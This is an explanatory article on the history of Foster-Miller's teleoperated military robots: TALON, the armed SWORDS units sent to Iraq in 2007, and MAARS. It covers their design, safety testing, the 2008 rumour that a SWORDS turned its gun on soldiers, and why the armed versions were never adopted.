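# QinetiQ North America's Foster-Miller robots: TALON, the armed SWORDS in Iraq, and MAARS

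## How did a bomb-disposal robot come to carry a machine gun?

TALON is a small tracked robot that soldiers use to inspect and disarm bombs from a distance. Foster-Miller, an engineering firm in Waltham, Massachusetts, designed it, and bomb-disposal teams first used it in the field in Bosnia in 2000. A few years later, the firm and the US Army mounted a machine gun on the same vehicle and called the armed version SWORDS. Three were sent to Iraq in 2007. In 2008 the company introduced MAARS (Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System), a successor built from the start to carry weapons.

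All three machines are teleoperated unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). A person at a distance drives the vehicle, and fires its weapon if it has one, while watching video from its cameras. Neither SWORDS nor MAARS was an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it.

### Foster-Miller and its owners

Foster-Miller, named after Massachusetts Institute of Technology graduate students Eugene Foster and Al Miller, opened in Waltham in 1956. Its engineers worked on vending machines, locomotive crash tests and vehicle armour as well as robots. The British defence company QinetiQ agreed to buy the firm for $163 million in September 2004 and completed the purchase that November, during the SWORDS project.

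QinetiQ was itself only three years old. According to the company's *Our History*, the UK Ministry of Defence split its research agency in two in July 2001 and prepared the larger part for privatisation as QinetiQ. The Carlyle Group, an American private equity firm, bought a stake in 2002. The British government was therefore still a part-owner of the firm during some of its work on the US Army's first armed ground robot.

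Foster-Miller became a subsidiary of QinetiQ North America, the name on most of the company's statements about the robots from 2008 onwards. That name is no longer used. In July 2020 QinetiQ (2020) announced a new security agreement with the US government, under which it merged its American defence work into a single company, QinetiQ Inc., now generally known as QinetiQ US. Ground robots have since become a lower priority. In *Divestment of US Federal IT Services* (2025), QinetiQ listed its four core US markets as maritime systems, advanced sensors, space and missile defence support, and persistent surveillance. Another change of owner is now likely. In November 2026 Serco Inc., the North American arm of the British contractor Serco, agreed to buy the US business for $292 million, according to a company statement published by Seapower Magazine as *Serco Inc. Acquires QinetiQ’s United States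 Business* (2026). Serco's American chief executive included bomb disposal among the specialities it would gain.

### TALON

TALON grew out of Tactical Mobile Robotics, a research programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The chassis weighs 75 pounds (34 kg) without payload and moves at about 5 miles per hour, according to *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006). This briefing is an insider account, since Charlie Dean managed advanced robots at Foster-Miller and Michael Zecca was the Army's project officer for SWORDS. With its arm folded, the robot is 86 cm long and 28 cm high, small enough to go through a doorway and climb stairs.

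The operator controls the robot from a portable case with a screen and controls, called an operator control unit. According to the trade website Army Technology, the unit weighs 15 kg and has a radio range of 500 to 800 metres in line of sight. A fibre-optic cable can replace the radio at distances of up to 300 metres. The robot can carry up to seven cameras, and the gripper on its arm can lift about 9 kg.

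After Bosnia, where the teams used TALONs to remove live grenades, the robots spent 45 days searching the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq made them common. According to QinetiQ North America's *2,000th TALON Military Robot Deployed* (2008), the company delivered the first thousand to the US military between 2001 and 2007, and the second thousand in only 13 months, by May 2008. Most of the robots dealt with roadside bombs. The company also claimed that a TALON could, on average, return to service after blast damage more than ten times before it needed replacing. Orders confirm that demand was high. Army Technology records a $400 million contract for more robots and parts in May 2008, and later counted over 4,000 TALONs in use with the US and its allies.

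In April 2007 the Navy's bomb-disposal technology division ordered 151 TALONs with spares for $26 million, or roughly $172,000 each. In June Foster-Miller won an $18.5 million order for 114 more, or roughly $162,000 each. The figure of about $6 million for one standard TALON that circulates online therefore can't be right. It may come from two March 2004 contracts that together were worth about that much.

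### From rockets to a machine gun

The idea of arming the robot came from its users. Anthony Sebasto, a technology manager at the Army's armament research centre (ARDEC) at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, told an industry conference that a deployed bomb-disposal unit had wanted a way to clear cave entrances, where there might be explosives or enemy fighters (*Lightweight Remotely Operated Weapon Systems*, 2005). A bomb-disposal sergeant at ARDEC took this up as what Sebasto called a "boot strap project". In little more than a month the project had two demonstrators, both existing TALONs with a reinforced arm. One carried the M202, a Vietnam-era shoulder-fired rocket launcher, and the other a six-barrel grenade launcher.

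Bob Quinn, who ran the TALON business at Foster-Miller, said soldiers had told the developers that their comrades were dying and that the bomb-disposal robot should have weapons on it. He was speaking to the Los Angeles Times for its January 2005 article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*.

A demonstration in Florida followed in 2003. The Army also showed the concept to its Stryker Brigade at Fort Lewis, and soldiers evaluated it in Kuwait in the 2004 fiscal year. Sebasto said the trials with the brigade led to the switch from rockets and grenades to ordinary small arms. The switch was practical because a robot that carries the squad's machine gun uses the squad's ammunition, and any friendly unit can reload it.

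The developers needed a better gun mount than a bomb-disposal arm, so they bought a remote weapon mount called TRAP from Precision Remotes, a small American firm. TRAP was also used to guard a nuclear power station. Foster-Miller fitted it to a TALON chassis. According to Quinn and Sebasto, the conversion took six months and cost about $2 million, and the cameras and night-vision equipment came from Army stock. "It's important to stress that not everything has to be super high tech," Sebasto told the Los Angeles Times.

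SWORDS could carry several weapons, including the M16 rifle and a .50-calibre sniper rifle. The version meant for the field carried the M249, a light machine gun, with about 350 rounds, enough for less than half a minute of shooting at the gun's full rate of fire.

Dean and Zecca described three jobs for SWORDS. On the perimeter of a base, it would keep watch from a forward position for two to eight hours, with a patrol every few hours. On reconnaissance, it would go ahead of soldiers on foot. During house searches, it would have a more aggressive role than guard duty, entering ground-floor rooms first, where they noted that it "can destroy hostile personnel".

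Sources disagree on the robot's weight, price and full name. Sebasto gave a combat weight of 180 to 190 pounds without the control unit, while Dean and Zecca said roughly 200. Both Sebasto's briefing and the newspaper put the price at about $200,000, with a target of $150,000, but a figure of $230,000 also circulates. Dean and Zecca's title expands the end of the acronym as "Remote reconnaissance Direct action System", and Foster-Miller's own data sheet, *Weaponized Talon*, has "Reconnaissance Direct-action System". The journalist Robert Bruce, who reported on a showing of the robot at the Army Science Conference in December 2004, wrote "Reconnaissance Detection System", as did the Los Angeles Times. The differences in weight are unimportant, but "detection" and "direct action" suggest rather different machines, and the Army's own engineers used "direct action".

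### From camera image to shot

Sebasto described five cameras and sights on SWORDS: driving cameras for day and night, another camera that panned and tilted so that the operator could look around, and a machine-gun sight with night vision. The Los Angeles Times counted four cameras. The robot sent the pictures by radio to a modified TALON control unit, a 30-pound box with two joysticks, a few buttons and a screen that could show up to four images at once.

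The operator had to stop the vehicle before shooting. The mount had no stabilisation, so it could not hold the barrel on target while the tracks moved over rough ground, and ARDEC had Foster-Miller disable firing on the move. Once stopped, the operator looked for a target in the video, decided what it was, and steered the gun onto it. Dean and Zecca gave the mount a swing of 30 degrees to either side, and the operator had to turn the whole robot to aim outside that arc.

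The operator then used the controls in a set order, first to arm the weapon and then to fire it. The control unit alerted the operator if communications had degraded. The firing command was encrypted and sent by radio, and the mount fired the gun electronically, either one shot at a time or on automatic.

A separate kill switch cut power to the platform. It worked beyond the range at which the operator could use the robot tactically, so a SWORDS that had moved out of that range could still, in principle, be shut down. The Army's request from the field was for a control range of 1,000 metres. For the first version, Dean and Zecca promised 400 to 800 metres in line of sight and only 100 to 200 metres where there were obstructions, as there usually are in a town.

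Software did not pick a target at any point in this sequence. "The only difference is that his weapon is not at his shoulder," Quinn said of the operator, adding that the weapon was up to half a mile away. Sebasto's briefing also covered a second project, in which ARDEC was adding microphones to a remote gun mount for Humvees so that the system could locate a sniper by sound and automatically swing the weapon towards the shot. That would have automated only the pointing, and Sebasto described no such feature for SWORDS.

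This kind of human control depends on the machine doing what the operator orders and nothing else. A teleoperated weapon can still fail because of a broken radio link or a loose wire, and it can make an uncommanded movement, meaning any motion of the chassis or the weapon that the operator did not order. The term does not mean firing. Foster-Miller later admitted to three such movements. They would be faults in a remote-controlled machine, not evidence that it had begun to make decisions.

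### Testing and delay

In January 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 SWORDS robots to Iraq, starting in March or April, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Army hoped to use an urgent materiel release, a procedure for getting equipment to troops before normal development is complete. This procedure still required a safety confirmation, in which the Army's test authority finds that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

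In May 2005, after the planned delivery date, Sebasto reported that the robot needed design changes before anyone could operate it in a war zone. Testing had halted while the programme dealt with the findings from two rounds of tests, in June 2004 and January 2005, which included 100 hours of reliability trials. Some of the results were good. The gun shot accurately from its steady platform, and the radio had a longer line-of-sight range than the developers had expected.

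Four issues remained unresolved. The most serious was whether the weapon stayed safe when communications failed or dropped out, and whether the operator would know about it. The testers also had yet to validate the feature that prevented firing on the move. The lithium batteries needed better controls for safe charging and discharging, and the indicator lights on the control unit had to be readable in sunlight. The first two issues were still unsettled four months after the Army had talked of shipping the robots, which shows how optimistic the schedule was.

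A year later Dean and Zecca reported better results. Two robots had run for 584 and 527 hours against a requirement of 300. SWORDS had passed tests in heat, cold and shallow water, and had survived a three-foot drop with minor damage. Rain had interfered with driving until engineers fitted shields over the lenses. In electromagnetic interference tests, the video screen sometimes went blank and the radio suffered interference, though Dean and Zecca reported no resulting safety issues. This is still a worrying result for a robot operated by radio and video, and both men had a stake in the programme.

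The trials also showed that SWORDS was at first harder to aim than the sales talk suggested. Quinn had told the Los Angeles Times that a soldier who could hit a basketball at 300 metres could hit a nickel with SWORDS. At the proving ground, operators had difficulty aligning the sights and finding and following targets until they had more training. They also had no way to measure the distance to a target, and a laser rangefinder would have to wait for a later upgrade.

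Dean and Zecca said in May 2006 that combat units would begin to receive SWORDS that summer. The Army approved the robot in June, according to Electronic Design's *Battle Droids Roll Into Harm's Way* (2006). By June 2007, it had become the first armed unmanned vehicle in the US Army to receive a safety confirmation, according to *Arming Robotic Systems* (2007), by Kim Jones and Leon Manole of ARDEC. Jones and Manole added that it was then guarding facilities, the mildest of the jobs its developers had planned for it. A safety confirmation covers only a stated use, so it did not establish that the robot was generally safe to drive around armed among soldiers.

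No SWORDS robots reached Iraq in the summer of 2006. They arrived in 2007, two years late, and there were three instead of 18. *Gun-toting robots*, a short magazine item, reports that they were immediately placed behind sandbags and that their users were ordered to keep them in fixed positions.

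## What happened to the three armed robots sent to Iraq?

The US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq in mid-2007, each with an M249 machine gun, and the 3rd Infantry Division took charge of them. There is no record of any of them firing in combat. The Army had authorised 80 more but never paid for them. These facts are fairly secure, but in April 2008 a story spread that one of the robots had turned its gun on American soldiers and that the Army then withdrew all three. Much of the confusion came from treating four separate questions as one: whether anything moved without a command, which part moved, where it happened, and whether the robots left Iraq.

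### Three robots instead of 83

Shortly before the deployment, Michael Zecca, the Army's project officer, said that up to 83 robots would go to Iraq if the Pentagon approved. He also admitted that the safety testing "has been a struggle" (Stew Magnuson, *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*, National Defense).

Three robots went to Iraq, but the other 80 were never sent. In August 2007, Ward's Military.com post *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* quoted Lt. Col. William Wiggins, a spokesman for the Army's acquisition office, who blamed "limited funding in fiscal years 2006-2007". SWORDS was not a program of record, so it had no budget line of its own. Wiggins said the Army had initiated an agreement between its armament research centre and its joint office for ground robots to speed up the creation of a funded programme.

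The money did not come, and in 2008 Magnuson reported that the acquisition office had still not asked for it. According to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) conference slides *Realizing an Armed Unmanned Ground System DoD Capability*, from the same year, the Defense Department recognised no requirement for armed ground robots outside Future Combat Systems, the Army's very large modernisation programme. This may be one reason the office had not asked. Wiggins made his statement within weeks of the first three robots reaching Iraq, and the 80 robots were already stuck for lack of money by then, so a malfunction in Iraq is unlikely to have been the original cause.

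The robots' role was modest from the start. *Infantry* (2007), an August item on the military news site StrategyPage, described SWORDS as an armed sentry and "not a combat droid". In October the site pictured it on Baghdad's unlit streets, calling on insurgents in Arabic to surrender. The October item also said that the commander of the division's 3rd Brigade had asked for twenty more, which would be good evidence that soldiers liked the robot. The request may be real, but StrategyPage gave no source for it, conceded that there were no reports of how the three had performed, and described the 80 unfunded robots as "on order".

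### A remark in Pittsburgh

The story that the robots had been withdrawn began with remarks by Kevin Fahey, the Army's program executive officer for ground combat systems, at the RoboBusiness conference in Pittsburgh in April 2008. Ben Crispin wrote later that year in the online magazine Strange Horizons that an audience member asked Fahey about SWORDS after a short talk, and that his answer was by all accounts vague. Fahey said that the gun had "started moving when it was not intended to move", but that it had never fired unexpectedly. Popular Mechanics published the remarks on 9 April.

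Other outlets then added details that Fahey had not given. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq* took his words to mean that the gun had pointed somewhere it shouldn't, "like at friendlies", and said that the Army had recalled the robots as a result. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades*, published on 11 April, said that a robot had swivelled round and apparently tried to aim at the soldiers beside it. The article was written as a joke about a thwarted "kill-droid rebellion", but it presented the incident itself as fact. A day later the story was on the discussion site Slashdot (2008), where it reminded one reader of the malfunctioning police robot in the film *RoboCop*.

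Gizmodo and The Register quoted one sentence from Fahey about a gun that moved. Neither quoted him as saying where the gun had pointed, that anyone was in front of it, or that this had happened in Iraq.

Gizmodo and The Register also relied on a second remark by Fahey, and its meaning depends on which version is right. They quoted him from Popular Mechanics as saying that once you have done something really bad, "it can take 10 or 20 years to try it again". Both took this to be about something that had already happened, and Gizmodo's headline reported that the Army was pulling the plug for that long. *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, a 2008 report by Magnuson that also drew on the Pittsburgh talk, gives a fuller, conditional version, in which Fahey said that "if something goes wrong", the Army might be unable to field an armed robot for another decade or two.

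Magnuson's version is much more plausible. Nobody had been hurt and no gun had fired, so Fahey had nothing "really bad" to look back on. The Register itself noted that he seemed to expect a new armed robot in the field within a year, which makes no sense if he had just announced a delay of a decade or two. Other officers worried about the same thing. Lt. Col. Matt England, who worked on requirements for ground robots at Fort Benning, the Army's infantry centre in Georgia, warned in 2009 that a mistake with an armed robot, especially the accidental death of a civilian, could set research back ten years. His warning appears in *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

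### The maker's denial

Within days, Foster-Miller spokesperson Cynthia Black called the story "an urban legend", according to *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, Gizmodo's correction to its earlier post. Black said there had been only three uncommanded movements, all before SWORDS received its safety certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, a motor failed and the robot slid backwards down a hill.

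The company had dealt with the first two faults by soldering the joints twice and adding redundant circuits. According to Gizmodo, nobody could do much about the third. Gizmodo described the motor as burnt out, while Crispin wrote that it had shut down to prevent overheating. If Crispin is right, the heavy robot lost power on a slope because a protective feature worked as designed.

According to Gizmodo, Fahey also corrected the record in an email to Danger Room, Wired's defence blog, writing that the robot was "still deployed" and that the Army would expand its use of such machines.

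In a press release quoted by Crispin, Foster-Miller said that there had been no uncommanded or unexpected movements "during this period, whether in-theatre or elsewhere". It described the three earlier movements as minor problems found in testing in the United States, and called any later comments about setbacks "hypothetical". It also said that the Army had never planned to buy more than three robots.

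That last claim is wrong. Zecca had spoken of up to 83, and Wiggins had confirmed in writing that the Army had approved 80 more. The word "hypothetical" fits Fahey's warning about the next 10 or 20 years, but not his description of the movement itself or his comment, which Magnuson reported, that "everybody lost confidence in it". Fahey said the trouble arose because the Army had developed SWORDS in answer to an urgent request and had hurried it along without thorough engineering. Foster-Miller's list of three faults is specific enough to be credible. Its assurance that there were no others is less credible, because the company had a successor to sell, MAARS, and shipped the first one to the military in June 2008.

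### The gun or the chassis?

Some part of a robot did move without a command, though it is harder to establish which part. Fahey admitted the movement even though his own office was responsible for ground combat systems, and Foster-Miller admitted three cases in its denial.

Fahey described movement of the gun, or of the turret in Magnuson's paraphrase. AFCEA's 2009 article lists "uncontrolled movements of its weapon" among the limitations of SWORDS. When one robot slid down a hill, though, the chassis clearly moved. Neither Gizmodo nor Crispin recorded which part the loose wire and the broken joint affected.

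Magnuson gave a different account in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, almost a decade after the deployment. He wrote that shortly before the three robots went to Iraq, the chassis of one moved without a command from its operator during a demonstration for senior Army officers, which made the officers nervous. He introduced this with the words "the story was", so it is probably second-hand. He had himself reported Fahey's account of the turret in 2008, and may have been correcting it or describing another incident.

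If the demonstration took place, it casts doubt on Foster-Miller's account. The Army reportedly approved the robot in June 2006, and the three robots reached Iraq a year later, so a movement "shortly before deployment" would most likely have come after the certification, when the company said there had been none. Either there was a fourth incident, or Magnuson's sources remembered one of the three known incidents as happening later than it did.

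The gun on SWORDS could not turn very far, which counts against the most dramatic version of the story, in which it swung round towards friendly troops. SWORDS was top-heavy, and its weapon could not turn more than 20 degrees from the front, according to AFCEA's *Combat Robot Ready for Limelight*, which relied largely on Charlie Dean of Foster-Miller. Dean's 2006 briefing had given 30 degrees to either side. On either figure, the gun covered a fairly narrow wedge ahead of the vehicle, and soldiers beside or behind the robot were outside it. A turret that rotates all the way round came only with MAARS.

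Even with this limit, an uncommanded movement of the gun could be dangerous. A barrel that drifts 20 degrees off its line points about 36 metres to one side at a distance of 100 metres, which is enough to aim it at a patrol returning to base. The robot could also have faced its own side if the whole vehicle had turned on its tracks, carrying the gun with it. The Register described the robot itself swivelling round, and Gizmodo wrote in its correction that robots "had swung around", but the words that both quoted from Fahey mention only the gun. The test also assumes that the limit held. A mechanical stop would hold regardless of what the electronics did, but a fault could in principle defeat a limit set in software.

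Radio trouble is another possible explanation. Crispin cited an interview in which people running the programme told Noah Schachtman of Wired that earlier versions of the robot had sometimes failed to respond to commands or responded late, by as much as eight seconds. They blamed transmission problems and said they had since changed the robot so that it rejected any command that did not arrive at once. If a gun turned eight seconds after the operator touched the joystick, it would look to a bystander very much as if it had turned by itself, even though the operator had commanded the movement. None of the officials offered this as the explanation for what Fahey described.

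Crispin suspected that the same problem had returned in Iraq, where American forces heavily jammed radio signals to stop insurgents from setting off roadside bombs. He argued that interference was far more likely to disrupt the robot's driving than to fire its gun, since the weapon mount required an encrypted authentication sequence and the TALON chassis was simpler. This is reasonable speculation, but Crispin had no report of a failure in Iraq. His dates also call for caution, because he had the robots arriving in early 2008, several months after Ward and StrategyPage reported them there.

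### In Iraq or before?

No official or company manager said that an uncommanded movement happened in Iraq. Foster-Miller said its three cases occurred during testing in the United States, and the demonstration Magnuson described took place before the deployment. In his quoted remarks, Fahey did not give a location.

The order of events also suggests that the robots' "involuntary movements" happened in the United States. The Army put the robots behind sandbags as soon as they reached Iraq, and *Gun-toting robots* gives the movements as one of the reasons. If the Army had that reason on the first day, the movements must have happened earlier. This fits what Magnuson later wrote in a column, that the three robots went to Iraq "under a cloud of mistrust".

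The sandbags may be a clue to what worried the commander. In the same column, Magnuson wrote that they weighed down the chassis so that the robots never left their positions. Weight on the chassis stops a vehicle from rolling away or swinging round, but it doesn't stop a gun mount from turning. This is only a hint, because soldiers put sandbags around most fixed guns.

### Withdrawn or restricted?

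The robots stayed in Iraq, at least for a time, and the Army was not treating them as banned weapons. Besides Fahey's email, the evidence includes a statement that Duane Gotvald gave to Popular Mechanics in April 2008 (reprinted in Shay's *Pandora's Box*, 2010). Gotvald was deputy project manager of the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which managed ground robots for the military. He confirmed that SWORDS was "in theater", that the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty, and that it had not yet used the machine gun in combat. He also said that "some technical issues still remain" and that the robot had no current funding. Slides from another 2008 NDIA conference, which include photographs taken as late as 1 May, still list three SWORDS as deployed, and eight more that Special Operations Command intended to buy.

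Lisa Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel who wrote the paper at the Naval War College, nevertheless introduced Gotvald's statement by saying that the test "was stopped before the robots fired a single shot". His statement supports the claim that the robots fired no shots, but not the claim that the test was stopped. The mistake is understandable, because Magnuson had also reported in 2008 that technical concerns had "halted the use" of SWORDS. Most likely the Army had halted the use that the developers cared about, which was driving an armed robot ahead of soldiers.

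Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller complained about that restriction. He told Magnuson in 2008 that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about sending the robots on combat missions for safety reasons and had kept them in fixed positions. If a mobile weapon isn't allowed to move, he asked, "why not just put it on a tripod"? Quinn wanted to sell more robots and had reason to play down the limits on their use, which makes his account of the fixed positions more credible. He was less candid, or perhaps less well informed, about the cause, since Magnuson's report attributes the account of the moving turret only to Fahey.

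Quinn saw a circular problem. The Army would not use armed ground robots freely until it had tactics for them, but it could not work out tactics until it had enough robots to train with. England, the officer at Fort Benning, agreed that the tactics were missing, but he had opposed the combat deployment, partly because he doubted the robot's mechanical reliability and partly because of poor training. "Nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot," he told AFCEA. England had gone on to persuade Foster-Miller to design MAARS, so he had some interest in dwelling on its predecessor's faults. But poor training would have been a problem even if SWORDS had never moved without a command, and the robots might well have spent their time in Iraq behind sandbags anyway.

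*Gun-toting robots* mentions cruder worries too. Critics pointed out that a child with a baseball bat could defeat the robot, or that someone could throw a blanket over it. Others asked why insurgents couldn't load it into a truck and drive off. According to a later rumour, the Taliban had done something similar and used the captured weapons against American troops. Kent (2012), an armour designer who favoured combat robots, dismissed this in the presentation *"Taliban Resupply Vehicle" To "Terminator"* as another urban legend that "simply never happened".

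The original story kept circulating after the corrections of 2008. A week after its first report, Popular Mechanics complained that others had used its work to start a false rumour, but added that the "technical issues" remained a mystery, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* (2008). Crispin reports that Foster-Miller then removed almost everything about SWORDS from its website except its denial. According to an article about another armed robot, which the Lifeboat Foundation was hosting years later, the Army had pulled SWORDS "off the battlefield" because of the moving gun.

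In 2013 QinetiQ North America was still disputing reports that the robots had been in Iraq only briefly. It said that SWORDS had been deployed for six years and had performed a combat role by protecting a site. That role matches what Gotvald described, if guarding a base in a war zone counts as combat. The six-year figure is harder to accept because American forces left Iraq in December 2011, about four and a half years after the robots arrived. It would require further service in another country or a generous way of counting. None of these accounts gives a date for the robots' return.

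## What did MAARS change, and why was it not adopted?

Foster-Miller unveiled MAARS in October 2007 at the US Army's annual exhibition in Washington, a few months after the three SWORDS robots reached Iraq. Like SWORDS, it was teleoperated. The Army and the Marine Corps tested it over the next nine years, and the troops who used it mostly liked it, but neither service adopted it. The mechanical faults of SWORDS were fairly easy to fix. It was harder to show that an infantry squad would fight better with an armed robot, and no known trial did.

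### Fixing the faults of SWORDS

Charles Dean of Foster-Miller told AFCEA in 2009 that his engineers had started the MAARS design from the shortcomings of SWORDS. The machine gun on SWORDS sat high on a narrow TALON chassis, so a careless driver could tip the robot over on uneven ground. MAARS is three inches wider and four inches longer than a TALON, with a lower centre of gravity.

Poor balance had also kept the gun on SWORDS from turning more than 20 degrees from the front. MAARS had a steadier chassis, so its turret could turn all the way round and raise the gun to 60 degrees, enough to aim at the upper floors of buildings in a narrow street. When civilians were nearby, the operator could point the barrel at the ground or away from them.

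But the full turret removed a safeguard that SWORDS had by accident. An uncommanded movement could point the SWORDS gun only within a narrow wedge, but it could in principle point the MAARS gun at anyone nearby. The company added other protections. Seffers's *Robots Arming for Combat Duty*, an article in AFCEA's magazine from around 2011, describes a lockout that stops the gun from firing towards the operator, an icon that shows where the weapon points, and a map of friendly forces. According to the technology site The Future of Things, the operator could also mark out "fire" and "no fire" zones. These protections help against human error in the confusion of a fight. They help less against a loose wire, because they restrict where the gun can fire, not where it can turn, and the operator could override the lockout.

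Soldiers can swap the gun turret on MAARS for a bomb-disposal arm that lifts about 100 pounds (45 kg), according to a company press release on the reference site Army Guide. With the arm fitted, the robot could also drag a wounded soldier. The company expected that using the same chassis for both jobs would lower the price. It also replaced the control unit with one that weighed 10 pounds. Seffers described the old one as a 50-pound suitcase, although earlier accounts of SWORDS had put it at 30 pounds.

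These improvements made the robot much heavier. MAARS weighed 350 pounds (159 kg) with four 40 mm grenades and 450 rounds for its M240B, a medium machine gun more powerful than the M249 on SWORDS. SWORDS weighed roughly 200 pounds. QinetiQ's *MAARS® Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System* (2021), a data sheet, lists a weight of up to 370 pounds, a top speed of 7 miles per hour and a battery life of 8 to 12 hours. MAARS had no armour, because armour would have slowed it and drained the batteries. "It gets its protection from being little and fast," Dean told AFCEA. But its weight became one of the soldiers' main complaints.

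### From loudspeaker to machine gun

SWORDS gave its operator few options between watching and shooting. A MAARS operator can first talk to people through a loudspeaker, then sound a siren or dazzle them with an eye-safe green laser. The next step is the grenade launcher, which can fire sponge rounds, tear gas or smoke. QinetiQ also counts buckshot as "less-lethal", though that label seems to understate the danger. High-explosive grenades and the machine gun are the last resort.

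Jason Montano, who managed MAARS for the company, argued that distance made this restraint more likely. "Because you are safe you don't have to make an instant decision," he said in Hambling (2013), *Are Robot Warriors Finally Coming to the Battlefield?*. He also thought that daylight and thermal cameras were good enough to tell civilians from combatants. His point about time is a good one, because a soldier who fears being shot has a reason to fire early. But extra time doesn't help with whatever is behind the target. In *Army and Marines* (2013), Col. Stuart Hatfield, who handled ground robots on the Army staff, noted that a drone's missed shot hits the ground, while a bullet fired along the ground keeps going and may hit a civilian. Forces News's *MAARS Mission* reports the same worry among commanders, since the gun's bullets travel beyond the range of the robot's sensors.

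By 2009 soldiers could also drive MAARS by voice, through an earpiece from the Ohio company Think-A-Move. The Army's infantry school had recommended this so that operators could keep their hands on their own weapons. Spoken commands could only steer the robot, and the operator had to enter firing commands by hand.

The Marines later extended the voice control to the gun. In October 2012 MAARS responded to about 40 spoken cues, including one to aim the turret in a given direction, according to Stars and Stripes' *Smart gun on wheels, robotic mule latest steps in automated warriors* (2012). It also corrected its aim for wind and distance. "You just put the dots on the target and pull the trigger," said Gunnery Sgt. Steven Sullivan, the project officer. A person still chose the target and fired, but MAARS did more of the aiming than SWORDS had.

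The company described MAARS as "armed, yet human-controlled" in its press release for the first delivery, carried by Army Guide (2008), and Montano said that nobody could fire the weapons without operator control. A company representative was less clear at a 2008 demonstration, saying that MAARS could detect the direction of incoming gunfire "and return fire", which might suggest that the robot shot back by itself.

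### The trials

Foster-Miller shipped the first MAARS in June 2008 under a contract from a Pentagon counterterrorism office. Hambling reports an original order for six robots, with plans for another 46 that included both SWORDS and MAARS, but could not establish how many the company delivered. The first robot needed more testing before the Army would give it a safety release.

That August the company showed it to military police at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Dubiel (2008) reported in *Robots can stand in for Soldiers during risky missions* that MAARS was demonstrated at a traffic checkpoint and then in a staged hostage rescue, where it went through a door blown open by another robot, then fired its machine gun. The battalion commander said that a hypothetical $300,000 robot would be worth the money if it saved one soldier's life. The event was a sales demonstration and tested very little.

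The experiments at Fort Benning in the autumn and winter of 2008 were more informative, because soldiers used the robots by day and night against other soldiers playing the enemy. They hid MAARS under the camouflage material that snipers wear and drove it close enough to the other side to eavesdrop through its microphones. The opposing troops became so frustrated that they sent out teams to hunt the robots. Dean told AFCEA that "in every case, the human controlling MAARS killed the counter-MAARS teams."

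This perfect score should be treated with some caution, because Dean worked for the manufacturer and did not say how many teams there were. The hunters had night-vision goggles but no thermal imagers, so a better-equipped enemy might have found the robots. Nobody had yet fired live ammunition from MAARS in an exercise. Lt. Col. Matt England of Fort Benning, who had pressed for the robot's design and called it the best in its category, said the testing was meant only to identify some of the robot's capabilities and was not a rigorous assessment.

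England wanted to measure how well a unit carried out a mission with MAARS and then without it. If the robot did well, an overseas trial under combat conditions would follow, and success there could lead to a program of record. He needed money and a unit with time to spare for the comparison, but could not say when he would get either. Published accounts of the later trials contain no such comparison.

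In October 2013 Fort Benning invited manufacturers to demonstrate their robots. MAARS took part alongside three rivals: iRobot's 710 Warrior, HDT Robotics' Protector and Northrop Grumman's CaMEL. Soldiers used a wireless controller to fire each robot's M240 at pop-up targets 150 to 200 metres away, according to AFCEA's *Army Tests Ground Robots*. Evaluators looked at general accuracy and how easy the weapon was to sight and load. "We were pleased with what we saw," said Lt. Col. Willie Smith, who led the base's ground robot branch, in Duke (2013), *Unmanned ground vehicles demonstrated*.

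The results don't show which robot was best, or that any of them was especially accurate. Each fired 50 to 100 rounds per target, and the Army was still tabulating the data when AFCEA reported on the event. The targets were also close. In a press release quoted in iHLS's *UGVs to demonstrate power, speed*, the Army had asked for robots that could engage targets out to 800 metres, at least four times as far. The Army was not buying robots at the event, which officials described as a look at the market that would help them write their requirements.

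The Marine Corps kept testing MAARS for longer. Its Warfighting Laboratory paid for a demonstration in a mock village at Fort Benning in 2010, where, according to Magnuson, the robot advanced and laid down suppressive fire as intended. An exercise in California followed in spring 2013. In July 2016, the 3rd Battalion, 5th Marines took MAARS on training patrols at Camp Pendleton before a larger experiment in the desert at Twentynine Palms, as Business Insider reported in *The Marines are testing this crazy machine gun-wielding death robot*.

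The desert experiment was the most realistic setting, at least on paper. The opposing Marines made their own plans and could win, and anyone who was shot left the fight, according to Rodarte (2016), *Refining the future force*. The public accounts praise robots in general but give no measurements of MAARS. The final report appeared on a Marine Corps website in 2018, and the message announcing it, the U.S. Marine Corps' *RELEASE OF FINAL REPORT FOR SEA DRAGON 2025 PHASE I EXPERIMENT CAMPAIGN* (2018), mentions unmanned ground vehicles only in the equipment list.

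In Rodarte's *Marines test future capabilities* (2016), Capt. Mike Malandra of the Warfighting Laboratory said that a robot should be the first to enter a building. But Forces News reports that Marines found MAARS too small to ram through doors and too big to move easily along narrow corridors.

### What a squad would lose

England's strongest objection was that a squad would lose a rifleman to gain the robot's machine gun. An Army infantry squad has nine soldiers, and each needs to be able to shoot, but whoever operates the robot can't use a rifle at the same time. The robot may also need covering fire from the others as it moves. If it breaks down, somebody has to recover the gun before the enemy does. England feared that armed robots might endanger more lives than they saved, because soldiers would have to protect them.

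In Schehl's *The Marines Are on the Hunt for Robots*, Marine Col. James Jenkins said that under fire, a robot's operator either becomes so absorbed in the robot that he loses track of his surroundings or "drops the controller and becomes a rifleman".

The company responded with voice control and lighter controllers, which helped with the driving. Someone still had to watch the video and decide whether to shoot. Jenkins wanted machines that could carry out a task without constant supervision, but he also asked whether Marines should let such a machine make life-or-death decisions. Remote control of MAARS kept a person in charge of the gun, but that person could not fight while operating the robot.

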